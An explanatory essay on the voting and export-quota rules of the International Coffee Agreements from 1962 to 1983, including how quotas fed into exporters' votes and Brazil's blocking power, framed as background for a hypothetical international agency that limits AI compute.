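# Votes and export quotas in the International Coffee Agreement, and what they suggest for an AI agency that limits compute

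## What was the International Coffee Agreement, and how did its quotas work?

The International Coffee Agreement was a series of treaties in which coffee-exporting and coffee-importing governments tried to steady coffee prices by limiting exports. Governments negotiated the first long-term treaty at the United Nations in New York in the summer of 1962, and it came into force provisionally on 1 July 1963. It set up the International Coffee Organization in London, with a Council of all the members as its highest authority. According to Dubois, in *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, the Organization began with 32 exporting members, which accounted for about 95 per cent of world exports, and 22 importing members, which accounted for about 90 per cent of world imports.

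The agreement's main tool was the export quota, a limit on how much each exporting member could ship in a year. Members voted on the quotas, and an exporter's share of the votes depended on its quota or, under the later treaties, on its past exports. If an international agency limited each country's AI computing capacity and allocated votes by that capacity, its limits would likewise affect how many votes each country had when setting later limits.

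### Why coffee prices swing

A coffee tree takes three to five years from planting to its first crop and then bears for another twenty-five to forty. Growers spend most of their money on land and planting and comparatively little on picking, so they harvest almost regardless of the price. Bilder, who was a State Department lawyer on the United States delegation that negotiated the treaty, traces the problem to these facts in *The International Coffee Agreement* (1963).

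Coffee drinkers respond to price about as slowly as growers do. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, cites an estimate that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts consumption by only about 2 per cent in the short run. At that rate, a 5 per cent shortage with no stocks to draw on would raise the price by roughly a quarter.

Frost in Brazil, which grew about half the world's coffee in the early 1960s, could cause far larger shortages than that. On 17 July 1975 a frost destroyed or severely damaged 1.5 billion of the country's 2.9 billion coffee trees. The New York price of Brazilian coffee rose from 68 cents a pound that month to $3.69 in April 1977. High prices lead growers in many countries to plant at the same time, but the new trees take several years to bear, and by then the shortage has often passed. The resulting glut lasts because growers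 are reluctant to uproot young trees.

A glut of this kind led to the 1962 treaty. Strong demand after the Second World War and Brazilian frosts between 1948 and 1953 had raised prices, and growers had planted heavily, especially in Central Africa. By 1955 the world's exportable production (the harvest less what the producing countries drink themselves) had overtaken demand. The average wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to less than 35 cents in 1962. Bilder puts world stocks in 1962 at about 66 million 60-kilogram bags, nearly a year and a half of world exports at the time. In 1968, World Bank staff also attributed the treaty to eight years of falling prices.

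### Why exporters and importers both joined

Exporters had already tried to hold up the price of coffee without the importers. Brazil destroyed some 78 million bags between 1931 and 1944, but growers elsewhere took advantage of the higher price to expand. From 1957, groups of exporters agreed on quotas among themselves. By 1960 one such agreement covered about 90 per cent of world exports, but in Bilder's account the quotas were too high to restrain anyone, and some members exceeded even those. Violations were hard to police because no importing countries were in the agreement.

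In *The Political Economy of Commodity Cartel Formation*, Robles-Baez, Medina and Bucheli (2025) studied the talks between Brazil and Colombia in the 1930s and concluded that a coffee cartel needed storage, expertise, government backing and a trusted outside party with the power to enforce it. The United States served as the enforcer in 1940. Under the 1962 treaty, the importing members took on this role as a group, and their customs officers could turn away coffee without the right papers.

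The United States bought coffee but helped keep its price from falling, mostly for reasons of foreign policy. Dubois counts ten developing countries that earned more than half their export income from coffee in the coffee year 1962–63, and Bilder estimated that each one-cent fall in the price cost Latin America about 45 million dollars a year in foreign exchange. President Kennedy announced in March 1961 that his government would cooperate in examining commodity markets case by case, whereas the Eisenhower administration had generally opposed commodity agreements. Foli attributes the change to a fear that economic failure in Latin America would spread communism, and adds that American coffee importers backed it because they worried about their supplies. The Cold War is probably not the whole explanation, since Robles-Baez and colleagues find that Washington already had a strategic interest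 in a coffee cartel during the Second World War.

The treaty also gave importers some protection. In the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (1963), members agreed to keep the general level of coffee prices from falling below that of 1962, but they set no higher target and recognised that consumers should have equitable prices.

### The main parties

The trade distinguishes four types of coffee. Three are arabicas: Colombian milds, other milds (washed arabicas from places such as Central America), and unwashed arabicas, mainly from Brazil. The fourth is robusta, a cheaper bean that suits blends and instant coffee. In the 1960s it came mostly from Africa. Buyers can replace one type with another to some degree, so each group of exporters had reason to watch what the others shipped. The table adds up the basic quotas in the 1962 treaty, which were the reference quantities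 members used to calculate each exporter's share.

| Exporters | Main type of coffee | Basic quota (million bags) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Brazilian arabicas | 18.0 | 39.5% |
| Colombia | Colombian milds | 6.0 | 13.2% |
| Thirteen other Latin American countries | Mostly other milds | 8.6 | 18.9% |
| African countries and territories, with Portugal's quota (chiefly for Angola) | Mostly robustas | 11.3 | 24.8% |
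| India, Indonesia, Trinidad and Yemen | Mixed | 1.7 | 3.6% |

Brazil and Colombia were losing market share to African producers and wanted fixed quota shares based on past trade. Brazil could also threaten a price war, which its stocks would have made very painful for everyone else. The African producers, several of them newly independent, expected their sales to keep growing and asked for shares that reflected potential production and changed with consumer demand. Many of the smaller Latin American producers depended heavily on coffee and wanted that dependence to count in their favour.

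Among the importers, the United States bought about half of all the coffee in world trade. Its delegation pressed for a realistic total quota and tried to stay out of the argument over how to divide it. European countries bought another two-fifths, led by West Germany, France and Italy. The Common Market countries among them gave preferences to coffee from former French colonies in Africa, and some taxed coffee heavily. Latin American delegations wanted both practices ended, and Brazil took no active part in the debates for several days over the issue. The Latin Americans obtained a statement that such barriers were undesirable and a procedure for reviewing them.

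### One quota year

Each year's calculation began with the basic quotas. To set them, negotiators averaged each country's exportable production over two or four recent years, cut that average by a percentage that was generally higher for larger producers, and then bargained over the result. Brazil had about 28 million bags available to export from the 1961–62 crop and received a basic quota of 18 million. The principal delegations reached the final deal at about 5:30 a.m. on 24 August 1962, a day before the conference went into recess. By then, last-minute concessions had pushed the sum of the basic quotas above expected demand.

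The coffee year ran from 1 October to 30 September. At least thirty days before it began, the Council adopted estimates of world imports and of exports from countries outside the treaty for the coming year. It used these to set the global annual quota, the total amount that exporting members could ship to importing members. To set it, the Council chose a single percentage and applied it to every basic quota. For the first year, the treaty fixed the percentage at 99 per cent to offset the inflated total of the basic quotas.

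El Salvador's basic quota was 1,429,500 bags, so at 99 per cent of that it could export 1,415,205. Had the Council chosen 90 per cent, it could have exported 1,286,550. Its quota share (its percentage of the global annual quota) would have been about 3.1 per cent either way, because everyone else's quota would have shrunk in the same proportion. Members could change the shares only by changing the basic quotas, which the treaty provided for reviewing in 1965.

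Next the Council split each annual quota into quarterly quotas of about 25 per cent each, to stop exporters from unloading the whole harvest at once. A member could ship no more than 30 per cent of its annual quota in the first quarter, 60 per cent by the end of the second and 80 per cent by the end of the third. El Salvador could therefore ship at most about 425,000 bags before the new year. It could add any unused quota from one quarter to the next.

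The Council could change the percentage during the year. Exporters had to report at the end of the eighth month whether they had enough coffee to fill their quotas, and the Council took any shortfalls into account. At first no adjustments were automatic, and the Council had to meet five times in the first two months. In March 1965 members agreed on a price range of 38 to 44 cents a pound and allowed the Executive Board, a committee of seven exporting and seven importing members, to adjust quotas within limits when prices left that range.

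Checking shipments was largely paperwork. Every shipment carried a certificate of origin from an agency in the exporting country, which sent a copy to London so that the Organization could add up each member's exports. Importing members agreed to refuse uncertified coffee from other members, though Foli notes that the Organization made this binding only from October 1964. An exporter that exceeded its quarterly quota had the excess deducted from a later quota. The second time, it lost twice the excess, and from the third time on it also risked expulsion. Sales to listed countries where people drank little coffee, including Japan and the Soviet Union, did not count against quotas.

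The treaties of 1976 and 1983 kept quotas but changed how they started and how members divided them. Quotas now applied only when prices were low enough, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (1986) has a separate article on suspending and reinstating them. The Council now distributed at least 70 per cent of the global annual quota by fixed shares and the rest in proportion to the stocks each exporter could show it held, instead of applying one percentage to a fixed list.

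### Two sets of 1,000 votes

Exporting members together held 1,000 votes in the Council, and importing members held another 1,000, however many countries were on each side. The votes were split evenly because United Nations rules for commodity agreements required producers and consumers to have an equal voice. Within each category, every member had the same number of basic votes, which was five under the 1962 treaty, or slightly fewer if the category had more than thirty members. Basic votes were unrelated to basic quotas. The remaining votes were divided among exporters in proportion to their basic quotas and among importers in proportion to their recent imports. No country could hold more than 400 votes.

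Most Council decisions needed more than half of the votes cast in each category. Fixing or adjusting quotas generally took a distributed two-thirds majority, meaning two thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two thirds of those cast by importers, counted separately. If every member votes, that is 667 of the 1,000 votes in each category. A proposal with all 1,000 exporter votes but only 650 importer votes fails, and 334 exporter votes are a blocking minority even when every importer supports the proposal. Exporters therefore could not set quotas on their own. The International Coffee Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* emphasizes this point in answering whether the Organization was a cartel.

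A country with 400 votes could have blocked a two-thirds decision by itself, and smaller members had objected to this at the conference. Brazil had close to 40 per cent of world exports and the United States about 52 per cent of imports, and both refused a limit of 300 votes. The compromise was a series of repeat ballots. If three or fewer countries in one category had caused the defeat, the Council could decide to vote again within 48 hours. If two or fewer caused a second defeat, it could hold a third ballot within 24 hours, and if only one country blocked the proposal on that ballot, the proposal passed. Bilder observes that the United States would therefore need at least one ally to defeat a proposal.

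Allies became easier to organise among importing countries. Under the 1983 treaty, the European Economic Community had no votes of its own but could cast its member states' votes as a single block on matters within its competence.

### The agreements and the quota periods

- **1962 agreement:** in force provisionally from 1 July 1963 and definitively from 27 December 1963. Quotas applied throughout.
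- **1968 agreement:** in force provisionally from 1 October 1968 and definitively from 30 December 1968. Exporters failed to agree on quotas for 1972–73, and in December 1972 members did not renew the economic clauses, the provisions that limited exports in order to influence prices. The treaty carried on without them from 1973.
- **1976 agreement:** in force provisionally from 1 October 1976 and definitively from 1 August 1977. High prices after the 1975 frost kept quotas out of use until 1980.
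- **1983 agreement:** in force provisionally from 1 October 1983 and definitively from 11 September 1985. Quotas continued, with a break from early 1986 to October 1987 when prices were high, until members suspended them in July 1989 after failing to agree on how to share them out.

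## How were exporters' votes calculated from quotas, and how did the rule change?

Under the 1962 and 1968 treaties, most of an exporter's votes depended on its basic quota, so a country that won a larger basic quota also gained votes. Under the 1976 and 1983 treaties, votes depended instead on how much an exporter had shipped to importing members in earlier years. Quotas still affected votes indirectly, because they limited those shipments, but the effect took years and other factors could interfere with it.

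| Treaty and article on votes | What most exporters' votes followed | Where basic quotas came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1962, Article 12 | Basic quotas | A list in the treaty, open to revision in 1965 |
| 1968, Article 12 | Basic quotas | A new list in the treaty |
| 1976, Article 13 | Average exports to importing members in four listed coffee years | A calculation from past exports to importing members (Article 30) |
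| 1983, Article 13 | Average exports to importing members in the preceding four calendar years | A Council vote, for quotas from October 1984 (Article 30) |

Importers' votes were based on actual trade from the start, so the 1976 change gave exporters roughly the rule that importers already had. The first three treaties used a three-year average of imports, and the 1983 treaty used a four-year average.

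### The 1962 formula

The rule for exporters fills only a few lines in the United Nations text of the 1962 treaty. As a formula, it is:

votes = b + (1,000 − n × b) × q ÷ Q

Here b is the number of basic votes per member, n is the number of exporting members, q is the exporter's own basic quota, and Q is the sum of all exporting members' basic quotas. Basic votes could not exceed 150 in total and the treaty allowed no fractional votes, so b fell from five to four when n was between 31 and 37.

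The formula uses the basic quota, not the annual one, so nobody's votes changed when the Council cut every exporter's annual quota by the same percentage.

Countries could also join as a group. Eight African countries formerly under French rule did so through the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization (OAMCAF, its French initials). The Council added their basic quotas together, so they lost no proportional votes, but they shared one set of basic votes instead of getting eight.

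Among importers, the ceiling of 400 votes limited the United States, which would otherwise have had roughly 470 votes in early 1965, assuming its share of members' imports matched its share of world imports. The votes above the ceiling were shared among the other importers. The ceiling had no effect among exporters, since a country would have needed about 45 per cent of all basic quotas to reach it. It also did not apply to proxies, so an exporter authorised to vote on behalf of another could cast more than 400 votes in all.

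### Brazil's 18 million bags

If every exporter with a basic quota in the 1962 treaty had joined, there would have been thirty exporting members, counting OAMCAF as one and Rwanda and Burundi as two. They would have had 150 basic votes between them, leaving 850 to divide in proportion to quotas. Brazil's quota was 18,000,000 of the 45,587,183 bags, or 39.5 per cent, so it would have received 335.6 of those 850 votes. Adding its five basic votes and rounding gives 341.

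Brazil's actual number of votes was higher. The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965), a report on the bill that let the United States carry out its treaty obligations, lists Brazil with 356 votes in February 1965.

Most of the difference arises because five countries with basic quotas had no votes. Haiti, Honduras, Kenya and Yemen had quotas in the treaty but do not appear among the members in the table. Nigeria was a member but had lost its votes because it had not paid its dues. Ghana, which had no quota in the original list, had joined. That left 26 voting members with 130 basic votes between them, and 870 votes to divide. Without the five countries, the basic quotas add up to 44,270,348 bags, of which Brazil had 40.7 per cent. The formula then gives Brazil 359 votes, three more than it had.

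Ethiopia probably accounts for the last three. Its original basic quota of 850,000 bags should have given it 22 votes, but the table lists 28, which would fit a basic quota of about 1.18 million. The Committee also records that a May 1964 adjustment to the quotas of two countries that it does not name added 355,000 bags to the total. If Ethiopia received most of that increase and Ghana had a small quota, Brazil's calculated vote falls to 356, and every other exporter in the table matches the formula to within one vote.

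Brazil therefore had 15 more votes than the original list implied, though its own basic quota had not changed. On this reconstruction, Ethiopia's larger quota reduced Brazil's total by between two and three votes. Both effects occurred because exporters shared a fixed total of 1,000 votes, so any change in one exporter's share had to be offset by the others.

At the early 1965 figures, one vote represented about 51,000 bags of basic quota, and each percentage point of quota share carried 8.7 votes. An extra million bags would have brought El Salvador about 18 votes but Brazil about 11, because the increase also raises the total, which dilutes the share from a country's existing quota, and Brazil already held two-fifths of the total.

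| Exporter | Basic quota, 1962 treaty (thousand bags) | Votes, February 1965 | Basic quota, 1968 treaty (thousand bags) | Votes, 1968 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18,000 | 356 | 20,926 | 332 |
| Colombia | 6,011 | 122 | 7,000 | 114 |
| OAMCAF (group) | 4,302 | 89 | 5,383 | 88 |
| Portugal | 2,189 | 48 | 2,776 | 48 |
| Uganda | 1,888 | 42 | 2,379 | 41 |
| Mexico | 1,509 | 34 | 1,760 | 32 |
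| El Salvador | 1,430 | 33 | 1,900 | 34 |
| Guatemala | 1,345 | 31 | 1,800 | 32 |
| Ethiopia | 850 | 28 | 1,494 | 27 |
| Cuba | 200 | 9 | none | 4 |
| Panama | 26 | 6 | none | 4 |

Basic votes favoured the smallest exporters. In 1965 Panama had one vote for every 4,300 bags of basic quota, while Brazil had one for every 50,600.

### The same rule in 1968, with exceptions

The United Nations Treaty Series' *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (1968) keeps the 1962 wording and adds one sentence, which gives an exporter without a basic quota no share of the remaining votes. This applied to countries that had exported less than 100,000 bags a year on average. They had annual quotas, which could grow each year by a tenth of the starting figure, but they had only their basic votes.

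The formula matches the initial votes printed in the treaty to within one vote for every exporter. The 34 exporting members had four basic votes each, which left 864 votes to divide in proportion to quotas. Brazil's quota was 20,926,000 of 55,041,000 bags, which gives it 328.5 of these votes and 332.5 in total, compared with 332 in the treaty. Brazil had 24 fewer votes than in 1965 despite a basic quota 2.9 million bags larger, mainly because the other voting members' combined quotas had grown faster.

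In both treaties the negotiators made some exceptions to the direct link between quotas and votes. Footnotes to the 1962 list allowed Haiti and the Dominican Republic to export 20 per cent more in 1963–64, and allowed Congo (Leopoldville), Rwanda and Burundi extra exports over the first three years, but these increases could never count towards votes. The 1968 treaty also allowed five countries extra exports that did not count towards votes. Venezuela, for example, could export as if its basic quota were 475,000 bags once it proved that it had the coffee, but its votes were based on 325,000. It would have had about two more votes if the difference had counted. Congo, which had 300,000 bags excluded in the same way, would have had nearly five more.

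Negotiators could therefore let a country export more without giving it more votes. They did this only for a few exporters, none of them large, and everyone else's votes still followed basic quotas.

### What a vote cost

More votes also meant a larger bill. In all four treaties, each member paid a share of the Organization's administrative budget equal to its share of all votes, exporters' and importers' together:

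contribution = budget × votes ÷ 2,000

On the February 1965 figures, Brazil would have paid 17.8 per cent of the budget and the United States 20 per cent. The senators who opposed the bill complained that the United States had "only one-fifth of the votes" when members changed quotas. One-fifth was its share of the budget, but the figure was misleading for decisions because the Council counted importers' votes separately, and the United States held two-fifths of those.

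A member that did not pay its contribution within six months lost its votes until it paid. Losing its votes did not reduce what it owed, because the Council calculated contributions as if no member had lost votes.

This gave exporters only a weak reason not to ask for too much, because the charge was tiny beside the value of the coffee. With a hypothetical budget of 2 million dollars, an exporter that gained one percentage point of quota share would have received 8.7 more votes and paid about 8,700 dollars more a year. One per cent of the 47.5 million bags allowed for 1964–65 was 475,000 bags, worth about 28 million dollars at 45 cents a pound, roughly the New York price in late 1964. Even if only a small part of that was profit, an exporter would have had no reason to turn down the quota to save on the contribution.

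The smallest members had more reason to care. Panama held 0.06 per cent of the basic quotas but, with six votes, would have paid 0.3 per cent of the whole budget. The basic votes that gave such a country more voting power than its trade justified also increased its contribution.

### 1976: votes from past exports

Tractatenblad's *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (1976), the Dutch government's printing of the treaty, sets out a new formula for exporters with a basic quota:

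votes = b + (1,000 − n × b − F) × x ÷ X

Basic votes work as before. F is the total of some fixed votes for small exporters, x is the exporter's average yearly exports to importing members, and X is the sum of those averages for all exporters with a basic quota. Coffee sold to countries outside the agreement does not count towards x.

Exporters that started with annual quotas of at least 100,000 but less than 400,000 bags had fixed votes, set for each in an annex, on top of their basic votes. Each exporter's quota could rise every year by 5 per cent of the starting figure, so one that began with 200,000 bags might have 240,000 four years later and the same fixed votes. It could ask for a basic quota instead, and would then give up its fixed votes and come under the main formula. Exporters that started below 100,000 bags had only basic votes.

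For the other exporters, the treaty listed the coffee years used in the average. It left out the four years from 1972–73 to 1975–76, when quotas had mostly lapsed.

| Votes in force | Coffee years in the average | How many of the four had export quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 1977 | 1968/69 to 1971/72 | 4 |
| 1978 | 1969/70 to 1971/72, 1976/77 | 3 |
| 1979 | 1970/71, 1971/72, 1976/77, 1977/78 | 2 |
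| 1980 | 1971/72, 1976/77 to 1978/79 | 1 |
| 1981 | 1976/77 to 1979/80 | 0 |
| 1982 | 1977/78 to 1980/81 | 1 |

The last column roughly measures how strong the indirect link was. In 1977, votes still reflected exports that the 1968 quotas had limited. By 1981, they reflected four years in which exporters had sold as much as they could, and an exporter's votes did not depend directly on any treaty quota. The link then began to return as years with quotas re-entered the average.

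Basic quotas were based on much of the same export record. If quotas had taken effect in 1976–77, Article 30 would have based them on average exports to importing members from 1968–69 to 1971–72, the same four years that determined votes. For exporters in the main formula, proportional votes and basic quotas would then have had exactly the same ratio as under the old rule, even though neither was calculated from the other.

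Votes and quotas could diverge later, because votes used a moving average and quotas did not. For quotas introduced in 1978–79 or afterwards, an exporter's basic quota was the higher of its average exports for 1968–69 to 1971–72 and its average for 1976–77 and 1977–78. For example, a country that exported 2 million bags a year in the earlier period and 1.2 million a year from 1976 on would still have a basic quota of 2 million bags, but its votes in 1981 would be based on 1.2 million. The reverse could happen if exports were growing. A country that exported 1 million bags a year in the earlier period, 1.6 million in each of the two years from 1976, and 2 million in each of the next two would have a basic quota of 1.6 million and votes based on 1.8 million.

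### 1983: the Council sets the quotas

The 1983 treaty kept the 1976 formula for votes but replaced its list of coffee years with a standing rule. In the United Nations Treaty Series text, x in the formula is the exporter's average exports to importing members over the preceding four calendar years. The first distribution, in October 1983, would have used exports from 1979 to 1982, which included nearly two years without quotas. From October 1985, all four years in the average had quotas, so the indirect effect of quotas on votes, through exports, was strongest.

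Small exporters again had fixed votes, listed in an annex. Most of them shared 4.2 per cent of the global annual quota, while Burundi and Rwanda each had a fixed quota of 450,000 bags in the first year and 470,000 after that. These countries' quotas could change without affecting their votes, directly or indirectly.

The larger change was in how exporters obtained basic quotas. The treaty fixed the shares for 1983–84. For later years, Article 30 required the Council to set basic quotas by 30 September 1984, to last at least two years. The Council needed a distributed two-thirds majority but did not have to follow a formula. Members thus voted on basic quotas, which determined most of what each exporter could ship to importing members (verified stocks determined the rest). Those shipments then determined later votes.

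Under the 1976 and 1983 rules, an exporter that shipped less than its quota could lose votes. A country with a basic quota of 1 million bags and only 800,000 to sell would have kept the votes for 1 million under the 1962 rule, but under the later rules its votes would have fallen towards the level for 800,000. The later rules therefore gave exporters a reason to fill their quotas even in a bad year, though probably a weak one compared with the income from the coffee.

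An exporter could not gain votes for long by exceeding its quota, because it lost 110 per cent of the excess from later quotas. If it shipped 100,000 bags too many in one year and gave up 110,000 in the next, its two-year total was 10,000 bags lower than if it had kept to the limit. Its average, and so its votes, would end up slightly lower too. After a third offence, it also lost its votes until the Council decided whether to expel it.

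### How a larger share reached the votes

Under the indirect link, a lasting gain in an exporter's share entered the four-year average gradually, about a quarter of it each year. Suppose a Council decision raised an exporter's share of the exports in the formula from 5 to 6 per cent from 1 October 1984, when the first basic quotas set by the Council were due to take effect. If total exports stayed level, exporters shipped evenly through the year, and 800 votes remained after basic and fixed votes, each percentage point in the average would be worth eight votes.

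| Votes set on 1 October | Calendar years in the average | Average share | Proportional votes, before rounding | Votes if they had followed quota shares directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1980–83 | 5.00% | 40.0 | 48 |
| 1985 | 1981–84 | 5.06% | 40.5 | 48 |
| 1986 | 1982–85 | 5.31% | 42.5 | 48 |
| 1987 | 1983–86 | 5.56% | 44.5 | 48 |
| 1988 | 1984–87 | 5.81% | 46.5 | 48 |
| 1989 | 1985–88 | 6.00% | 48.0 | 48 |

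The first step is small because only the last three months of 1984 fall under the new share. Each full calendar year after that adds two votes, a quarter of the gain. A loss of share would have reduced an exporter's votes just as slowly, so a declining exporter would have kept some of its old votes for years.

The exporter would have received all eight votes only in October 1989, just after the last coffee year for which the treaty had set limits on imports from non-members. The Council could have changed basic quotas again much earlier, with effect from October 1986. Members would have decided this with the votes set in October 1985, when the exporter's extra percentage point of trade had earned it half a vote. Under the 1962 rule, the exporter would have had all eight.

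## When did a quota decision also shift power, and did power shape quotas?

A quota decision shifted votes when it changed exporters' shares, but most of the Council's routine decisions left shares almost unchanged. Large exporters could use their votes to block changes they disliked. There is less evidence that votes helped any exporter win a larger share.

### Which decisions moved votes

Under the 1962 treaty, exporters' votes depended on their basic quotas, so a uniform change in annual quotas did not affect votes. Even if votes had depended on annual quotas, a uniform change would not have affected them, because every exporter's share would have stayed the same.

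The treaty also made the total easier to change than the shares. Changing either normally required a distributed two-thirds majority, but when prices moved sharply, members could revise the total of the quarterly quotas with more than half of the votes cast on each side. This exception did not cover shares, and the treaty scheduled only one review of them, in the last six months of the 1964–65 coffee year.

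By the 1980s, many changes in the total quota needed no new vote. Arnold (1987), a master's thesis on the agreement as a cartel, reports that quotas rose or fell by a preset amount whenever a fifteen-day average of coffee prices left the agreed range. Arnold argues that this rule spared members a political argument each time prices moved.

| Event | Effect on votes, 1962 rule | Effect on votes, 1983 rule |
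|---|---|---|
| Every quota rises or falls by one percentage | None | None if all exporters fill their quotas, otherwise small |
| The Council revises basic quotas | Full effect from the next coffee year | Gradual, over about four years |
| Some exporters ship less than their quotas | None | Votes move towards those that filled theirs |
| The Council changes how much of the total depends on stocks | Did not arise | Gradual, towards or away from exporters with large stocks |
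| A country joins or leaves, or loses its votes | Immediate | Immediate |

A uniform change in quotas could shift votes under the 1983 rule because votes followed actual shipments. Suppose one exporter has a quota of 1 million bags but only 800,000 to sell, while the others have quotas totalling 9 million and fill them. If the Council cuts all quotas by a fifth, the first exporter still ships 800,000 bags and the others ship 7.2 million. Its share of exports that year rises from 8.2 to 10 per cent. Its four-year average rises to about 8.6 per cent, which is worth roughly three more votes if 800 votes depend on exports. A uniform increase has the opposite effect and favours exporters with coffee to spare.

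The 1983 treaty went further by moving unused quota between countries. Exporters had to declare any shortfall so that others could ship the coffee instead. If a country had not declared its shortfall by the sixth month, the Organization added the amount to the next year's quota and gave it only to members without undeclared shortfalls. The extra shipments counted towards the votes of the countries that made them.

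Stocks had a similar effect. Under the 70:30 split between fixed shares and stocks, an exporter with 5 per cent of the fixed part and 8 per cent of the stocks would have received 5.9 per cent of the quota. If the Council had changed the split to 80:20, the same exporter would have received 5.6 per cent. Members could therefore argue over shares without reopening the basic quotas.

### From shares to votes and back

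Each country had one vote at the 1962 conference, so weighted votes played no part in setting the first basic quotas. Bilder reports that the smaller traders meant to use their equal votes to keep the large ones from ignoring them. Quotas and votes could begin to influence each other only after the treaty came into force. The 1962 basic quotas determined the votes that members held at the 1965 review. If the review had changed the quotas, the Council would have recalculated the votes on 1 October 1965, and members would have used the new votes in later decisions.

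How strongly such a loop feeds on itself depends on how much quota an extra vote can win. On the early 1965 figures, one percentage point of quota share brought 8.7 votes. Let r be the number of percentage points that each extra vote wins at the next review. An initial gain of one point then grows, over many reviews, to:

total gain = 1 ÷ (1 − 8.7r)

If r were 0.02, a value invented for illustration, each vote would win about 9,000 bags. The first point would bring 8.7 votes, those votes would win another 0.17 points, and the total gain would level off at about 1.21 points. The gain would keep growing only if r reached 0.115, so that each vote won about 51,000 bags, as much basic quota as a vote represented. Even then, the ceiling of 400 votes would eventually have stopped it.

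The indirect link weakened the loop further. In the previous section's example, an exporter that gained one point of share in October 1984 had only half an extra vote when members could next change basic quotas. With r still at 0.02, that half vote adds 0.01 points of share.

Quota shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one exporter could gain share only if others lost it, and losers who together held 334 exporter votes could block the change. This probably limited the loop more than the delay did. It also made votes more useful for keeping a share than for enlarging it.

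### How many bags Brazil's block was worth

Brazil had 356 votes in February 1965. It needed 334 to defeat a two-thirds proposal by itself on a first ballot when every exporter voted. Each vote corresponded to about 51,000 bags of quota, so Brazil could have given up about 1.1 million of its 18 million bags to other voting members and still had 334 votes. If it had given up more, it could not have defeated such a proposal alone.

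Pichop and Kemegue's *International Coffee Agreement* (2005) reprints the Senate committee's table with 346 votes for Brazil and 38 for Indonesia. The formula gives Indonesia only 28. Giving Brazil 356 would keep the total at 1,000, so a copying error probably moved ten votes from Brazil to Indonesia. If Brazil did have 346 votes, its margin was 12 votes, or about 600,000 bags.

The margin also depends on what happens to the bags.

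| Change in basic quotas | Size of change that leaves Brazil with just 334 votes |
|---|---|
| Brazil's bags go to other voting members | 1.1 million bags |
| Brazil's quota falls and nobody else's rises | 1.8 million bags |
| Other members' quotas rise and Brazil's stays the same | 3.0 million bags |

The last row matters most, because Brazil could lose its power to block decisions without any cut to its quota. Something close to this happened in the 1968 treaty, which gave Brazil a larger basic quota but left it with 332 votes, two short of a blocking minority.

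The loss was partial, because the treaties counted only the votes of members present and voting. If other exporters with a total of five votes stayed away, 995 votes remained, and 332 was again more than a third.

No other exporter could block a proposal alone. The table groups the February 1965 votes by region, using 356 for Brazil and 28 for Indonesia.

| Exporting members | Votes | Short of 334 by |
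|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 356 | – |
| African members, with Portugal | 267 | 67 |
| Eleven other Latin American members | 209 | 125 |
| Colombia | 122 | 212 |
| India, Indonesia and Trinidad | 46 | 288 |

The African producers wanted shares that could change with demand. Even if every exporter except Brazil had supported this, it would have received only 644 votes and failed on the first ballot. To block a change that hurt them, the African producers would have needed another 67 votes from exporters elsewhere.

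Votes had other uses too. Any member with 200 votes could call a special session of the Council, and Brazil was the only exporter with that many. Candidates for the Executive Board needed at least 75 votes to win on the first ballot. Brazil, Colombia and OAMCAF, the French-speaking African group, could each reach this minimum with their own votes, while a small exporter needed the support of other members.

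### Why Brazil still needed an ally

The repeat ballots in Article 14 gave Brazil less power to block proposals than its share of the votes would suggest. A proposal passed if only Brazil still opposed it on the third ballot, so Brazil alone could delay a decision by about three days at most. The 1983 treaty kept the same rule.

Brazil could defeat the proposal for good if one ally also voted against it in all three ballots. Even Panama, with six votes, would apparently have been enough, because there would then have been two opponents instead of one. The wording leaves some doubt, since it refers to a defeat "because of the negative vote of one exporting Member". If Brazil had 356 votes, a lawyer could argue that Brazil alone had caused the defeat, even though Panama had also voted no.

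Brazil might also have found help among the importers. Each repeat ballot needed the approval of a majority of the members present, and of more than half of the votes cast by exporters and more than half of those cast by importers. The United States had 400 importer votes and West Germany 120. Together they could have blocked a second ballot, and the proposal would then have failed.

A group of smaller exporters could have blocked a proposal more firmly than Brazil could. Colombia, OAMCAF, Portugal, Uganda and Mexico together had 335 votes in February 1965. The Council could not have used repeat ballots against these five, because such ballots applied only when three or fewer members on one side had defeated a proposal.

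The rule also made it easier to take quota from Brazil and divide it among all the other exporters. Brazil would have been the only exporter with a natural reason to oppose such a proposal, which could have passed on the third ballot if the importers agreed and no other country sided with Brazil. Brazil was therefore protected partly by its ability to offer some other country a better deal.

This also means Brazil lost little when it fell below 334 votes. It already needed an ally to make a veto last, and at 332 votes almost any ally would have had enough votes to restore the block.

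### What happened if members failed to agree

The value of a veto depends on what happens when it blocks a decision. The 1962 and 1983 treaties set opposite defaults for what would happen if members deadlocked over basic quotas.

| Members fail to agree on | 1962 treaty | 1983 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quotas | The old basic quotas stay in force | Quotas are suspended |
| The annual total or the conditions for quotas | The quota articles name no fallback | If prices are low enough, the Executive Director sets a total. Quotas lapse if members still cannot agree within the first quarter |

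Under the 1962 agreement, exporters would keep their quota shares, and the votes that came with them, if the 1965 review ended in deadlock. This default favoured Brazil and Colombia, which were losing ground to African producers and could expect smaller shares from a new bargain.

Bilder judged that the 1962 compromise generally favoured the Latin American wish for fixed shares. African delegations had proposed holding back part of the total as a reserve for the Council to give later to exporters of coffee types whose prices were rising. They got only a resolution asking the Council to suggest, by the third year, how quotas might respond better to competition and consumers' choices.

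On the last evening before the conference recess, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Honduras, Ecuador, Haiti, Nicaragua and India protested that their quotas were too low. In February 1965, five of these countries had votes, 100 in total. That was too few to pass or block a revision, and without a revision their basic quotas stayed the same. Their stronger threat was to leave, since the treaty made withdrawal quick and easy.

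Under the 1983 treaty, a deadlock over basic quotas ended the limits on everyone's exports unless the Council decided otherwise, which also took a distributed two-thirds majority. Blocking a new allocation no longer preserved the old one, so an exporter had to compare what it could earn under its proposed quota with what it could earn in a free market.

A simple comparison shows who gained. Let q be an exporter's quota and x the amount it could sell without one. Let P be the price per bag with quotas and F the lower price without them. Leaving aside costs and sales to non-members, the exporter earns more with quotas if:

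q × P > x × F

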